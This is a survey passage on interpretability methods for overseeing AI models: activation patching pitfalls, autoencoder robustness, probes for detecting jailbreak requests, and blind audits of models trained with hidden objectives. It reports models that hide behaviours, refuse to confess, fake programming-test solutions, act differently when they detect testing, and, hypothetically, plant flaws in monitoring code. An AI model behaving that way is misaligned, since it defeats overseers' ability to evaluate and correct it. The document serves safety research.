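Editing a sparse autoencoder's features brings an extra difficulty, because the autoencoder reconstructs the activity imperfectly. Suppose two neurons have the activity (3, 5) and the autoencoder describes it as 5 units of "law", which gives (3, 4). If a researcher switches off "law" and inserts the new reconstruction, the activity becomes (0, 0). This also deletes the 1 unit that the autoencoder had missed, so any effect on the output could come from either change. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that avoids the problem:

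new activity = old activity + (edited reconstruction − original reconstruction)

The result is (0, 1), and only "law" has gone.

### A patch that works by an unused route

Even a clean intervention can give the expected answer for the wrong reason. Makelov and colleagues built a tiny network that simply returns its input. It turns an input x into three internal numbers, (x, 0, x), and calculates

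output = 2 × (second number) + (third number)

The network ignores the first number, and the second is always 0, so only the third affects the output. The table shows what happens when a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in activity from a run on 5.

| What the researcher patches | Internal numbers | Output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| first number | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| second number | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
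| third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| equal mixture of the first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the first number differs by 4 between the two runs and the second is the same in both. Patching along the mixture splits that difference equally, adding 2 to each number. The change in the second number then adds 4 to the output. The mixture normally carries nothing through the network, but someone who saw only the output would conclude that it carries the input. Patching the two halves separately reveals the mistake, because neither changes the output on its own.

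Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2. In an unfinished sentence, Mary and John go to a shop, and John then hands a bottle of milk to somebody. The model gives "Mary" about 33 times the probability of "John" as the next word. The researchers patched in activity from sentences that named the two people in the opposite order. In the table, 0% means the patch had no effect on the preference for "Mary", and 100% means it removed that preference.

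| What the researchers patched | At one layer's internal neurons | In the running total that all layers add to |
|---|---|---|
| all the activity | −8% | 124% |
| one learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| the same direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

At the layer's neurons, copying everything slightly strengthened the preference for "Mary", but copying one direction removed nearly half of it. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers took out the part of the direction that has no effect on the rest of the network, as one would expect from an unused route. The same check made little difference in the running total, so the direction there is a better candidate for something GPT-2 uses.

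Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) dispute the idea of a dormant route in *Whose Effect Is It?* and offer a more general account of why patching one part of a model's activity can have a larger effect than patching all of it. They prove that if the activity is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up approximately to the effect of patching everything. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts move the output in the opposite direction.

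The method that learns which direction to patch can make this more likely. Its usual training objective rewards larger changes in the output, so it tends to find directions whose effects the rest of the activity would normally cancel. In a small model that classifies film reviews, patching one learned direction changed the output three times as much as replacing the entire review. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the method to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared in 14 models. A larger effect is therefore not stronger evidence by itself, just as a high interpretability index meant less once a program had optimised it.

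### Matching the evidence to the claim

The patch along the mixture would work perfectly well for controlling the tiny network and fails only as an explanation of how the network works. Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish these kinds of claims and set out the evidence each one needs. The examples and the last column here apply their framework to overseeing a deployed model.

| Claim | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence | What the overseer could do |
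|---|---|---|---|
| **Description:** "this feature responds to poisons" | selected texts that activate it | the label also works on near misses and distinguishes the feature from similar ones | see which topics are present |
| **Prediction:** "this feature reveals dangerous requests" | a correlation in the training data | it works on new kinds of data and beats a simple method given the same information | raise an alarm |
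| **Control:** "strengthening it makes the model refuse" | a few chosen successes | it beats simple methods, and researchers have measured side effects | change the model's behaviour |
| **Mechanism:** "the model refuses because of this feature" | behaviour changes, without adequate controls | researchers have tested other routes and ruled out reconstruction error | predict behaviour in new situations |

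Comparing an interpretability method with a simpler one often changes how useful it appears. One benchmark in the survey tests how well methods control the language in which Llama 3.1 8B answers. Steering with the difference between average activations scored 84.5, while steering with autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods were applied at different layers, which may explain part of the gap. Prompt wording can matter just as much. Another method in the survey, based on circuits for sentiment, improved a classification score by 37 points with one wording and by 3 with another.

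### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu argued in May 2026 that anyone who makes a causal claim about a network should say what must be true for the evidence to support it. Activation patching, for example, needs at least three assumptions. The parts under study must include every route that matters, the measured output must reflect the behaviour in question, and the patch must not open a route that is normally unused. Patching the tiny network does open such a route.

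They ask researchers to follow five steps:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section.
4. For each one, test it, estimate what would change if it were false, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

Suppose a developer reports that switching off a circuit stopped a model from deceiving its testers. An overseer can expect the change to hold after release if the circuit includes every route to deception, but not if it includes only the routes the tests happened to use. The test results look the same in both cases, so she needs to know why the developer thinks the circuit is complete.

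Lin and Liu support their proposal with two audits. None of the ten papers in the first audit had a section on such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. None of the 30 papers in the second had one either, but the people coding them saw only abstracts and basic details, where such a section would be unlikely to appear. The first audit is therefore the better evidence, although its papers were not a random sample. The argument does not depend on the counts. Lin and Liu acknowledge the risk that authors would copy standard lists of assumptions without testing any.

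### What a formal bound guarantees

Explanations based on autoencoders describe an approximation of the model's activity, so they are only as good as that approximation. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) examines how rewording a sentence affects the match between the two. In its opening example, replacing a word with a synonym changes the most active features from ones about growing a pathogen to ones about workplace culture. An auditor who relied on those features would let a dangerous request through.

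They compared the 20 most active features before and after rewording:

overlap = (features on both lists) / (features on either list)

Two lists of 20 features that share 10 have an overlap of 10/30, or 0.33. The table gives the average overlap across layers for autoencoders on three models, under rewordings designed to disturb the features.

| Model | One word replaced with a synonym | Whole sentence rephrased |
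|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.54 |

Not every change is an error. GPT-2's own next-word prediction changed for 21% of the one-word replacements, and an accurate stand-in should reflect those changes.

Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured the mismatch directly. For a whole region of possible activity around a sentence, they looked for the smallest δ such that

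|model's value − stand-in's value| ≤ δ

for every number in the layer and every point in the region. Searching for bad cases shows that δ must be at least a certain size, and a verification program proves that it need not be larger than another. In GPT-2 both limits were substantial and tended to grow in later layers.

These results concern particular stand-ins, one layer at a time, and most of the detailed ones are for GPT-2, so they don't prove that mechanistic explanation is impossible. When Ladner and Althoff retrained an autoencoder with the verification in mind, the proven upper limit fell by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the top 20 features could be proven to stay on the list throughout the region. The regions are also too small to link the guarantees from layer to layer, so nobody can yet certify a whole model this way. An overseer with such a certificate would know that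 the stand-in's numbers were close to the model's, but not whether the labels were right or whether the autoencoder had a feature for every danger.

### Autoencoders against simple probes

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether autoencoders help with a practical task. They wanted to detect harmful requests to a chat model, including requests disguised with "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The rival method was a *linear probe*, which multiplies each number in the model's activity by a learned weight and adds up the results:

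score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

A probe needs examples that people have labelled as harmful or harmless, and its score comes with no explanation. The researchers expected a detector built from a few meaningful features to work better on unfamiliar requests, because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

The researchers trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with different jailbreaks. They scored each detector by the chance that it rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training data well. Detectors that combined several features did nearly as well as the probe on familiar prompts but worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers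 had predicted.

The autoencoder's reconstruction lost some of the relevant information. On unfamiliar prompts, a linear probe that used the reconstructed activity scored about 0.05 lower than one that used the original activity, ranking about 1 pair in 20 wrongly instead of 1 in 1,000.

The autoencoder did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. One of the features that best separated the two groups of prompts seemed to respond to question marks, which led them to notice that only the harmless examples contained questions. They corrected the data before comparing the methods, which probably helped the linear probe as well. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also found autoencoders promising for spotting such flaws, but got similar results with simpler methods.

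After this and other disappointing results, the DeepMind team gave autoencoder research a lower priority. The test doesn't show that autoencoders fail in general, because harmful intent may not be a single concept inside the model, or this autoencoder may have missed how the model represents it. But for an overseer who already knows what to look for and has labelled examples, a probe is more accurate and takes less compute. She can use it to detect that a request is probably harmful, but not to learn why the model responds as it does.

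### Searching for hidden behaviour

Probes are less useful when nobody knows what the problem is. In a *blind audit*, one group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden objective and another group tries to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts the best-known human audit, in which three of four teams discovered that a model had learned to exploit flaws in how its training was scored. The methods from that audit also included prompting techniques that need no access to the network's internals, so the success may not have been due to mechanistic explanation.

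Sheshadri and colleagues set up a much larger test with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secretly favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations, and further training had taught it not to confess. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, acted as the investigator and could question each version and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

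| Extra tool | Needs access to internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | no | 35.5% |
| steering towards honesty | yes | 22.3% |
| a helper model that writes openings for the target's answers | no | 51.6% |
| a helper model that makes the target write as a user | no | 53.2% |
| a helper model that writes plain text for the target to continue | no | 58.0% |

Steering did harm because it often produced false confessions, which the investigator followed as leads. On the models that were easiest to audit, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, the tools lowered it by almost 4 percentage points.

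In one case, the investigator discovered a model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts without autoencoder features, in 8 with them, and in 15 with the plain-text tool. In another, the features pointed to competitive programming, which was closely related to the model's hidden habit of faking solutions to programming tests, but the investigator never identified the habit. A stronger investigator might have used the same evidence better. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports similarly uneven results. All three internal tools helped an auditor find racial bias, but steering made it harder to find age bias.

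Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour. If an audit finds 58% of such behaviours and never flags a model without one, a clean result lowers the chance to about 4.5%. For the hardest models in the benchmark, the average success rate was 22%, so a clean result would lower the chance only to 8%. The benchmark did not measure false positives, since every model had a hidden behaviour and the investigator always had to make ten guesses. The deliberately trained behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that arise by accident.

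Developers have also used internal evidence before releasing models. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it found no misaligned behaviour, apparently because the model detected that it was being tested. Researchers measured the difference between the model's internal activity on prompts that described a test and on prompts that described a real user, then subtracted that difference while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. An overseer could conclude that the original 0% was too low, but not that the rate after release would be 8%, because subtracting activity can disturb a model in other ways and the tests do not represent ordinary use.

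In 2026, descriptions led Anthropic to faulty examples in the training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers treated the descriptions as grounds for a suspicion they could check against the data, which is safer than treating them as findings. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* lists current interpretability techniques using a scheme that dates back to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's published report on testing that model. These methods are evidently now part of pre-release testing, but the list doesn't show how much any of them influenced a decision to release.

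### What the research should aim for

Dan Hendrycks, a longstanding critic of mechanistic interpretability, argues against it in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). He sees no reason to expect a neural network to reduce to simple mechanisms, and compares this to the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by following every molecule. A leading model takes up terabytes, and he argues that compressing it into an explanation a person can keep in mind, perhaps a paragraph, would lose the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. He adds that a decade of work has produced exciting methods that later failed. For example, one method for highlighting the important parts of an image gave almost the same pictures after researchers replaced layers of the network with random values.

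The argument about size is strong against a short explanation of an entire model but weaker against an explanation of one behaviour, which can leave out most of the network. Gao and colleagues, for instance, used a small circuit for closing brackets to predict a mistake that the full model then made. Hendrycks also raises the loss of unusual cases, which is a more serious problem. Fuzzy researchers faced it when their programs deleted rules for rare situations. Hendrycks would rather study broad patterns across many neurons and use them to detect and change properties such as honesty. This approach also relies on the model's internal activity, so he disagrees with mechanistic researchers mainly about the level at which to study it.

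In December 2025, the DeepMind team moved some way towards this position. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that his team now starts with a goal that matters for safety, such as stopping models from noticing that they are in a test. It then chooses a *proxy task*, an objective task on today's models that should indicate progress towards the goal. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they look for a task that would show whether they have found anything true and useful. Nanda was persuaded of the need for such tasks by his experience with autoencoders. His team had spent months improving how well autoencoders reconstructed a model's activity, but had learned little about what the autoencoders were good for. By trying them on practical tasks, the team found that they were good at suggesting unexpected explanations and poor at detecting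 or changing a concept that researchers could already name.

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh objects that such tasks can lead researchers to neglect understanding. A method can improve a safety score without revealing how the model works, and a real discovery may not improve any score at first. If researchers continue only projects that beat simpler methods on a task, they will abandon some of those discoveries. The choice of task matters because a detection score measures only how well a method detects something, while predicting a model's behaviour in a new situation directly tests researchers' understanding.

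Supporters of more ambitious work want to keep trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They argue that nobody can say in advance which discoveries will matter, and that proxy tasks cover only the dangers people have already thought of. Some of the present obstacles may also be temporary. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga blames part of the autoencoders' poor record on vague automatic labels, which should improve as the AI systems that write them do. Smith and colleagues, despite their own results, concede that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw in autoencoders from a fixable one.

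The two sides also disagree about what an overseer needs to know. A complete account of a network could in principle establish that it contains no hidden objective, which no probe or audit can do. Nanda considers that aim too narrow. In his example, a model has put a serious security flaw into important monitoring code. Its developers would need to know whether it was confused or acted deliberately, and they would need evidence that would convince other people. He thinks researchers can answer that question without understanding the rest of the network.
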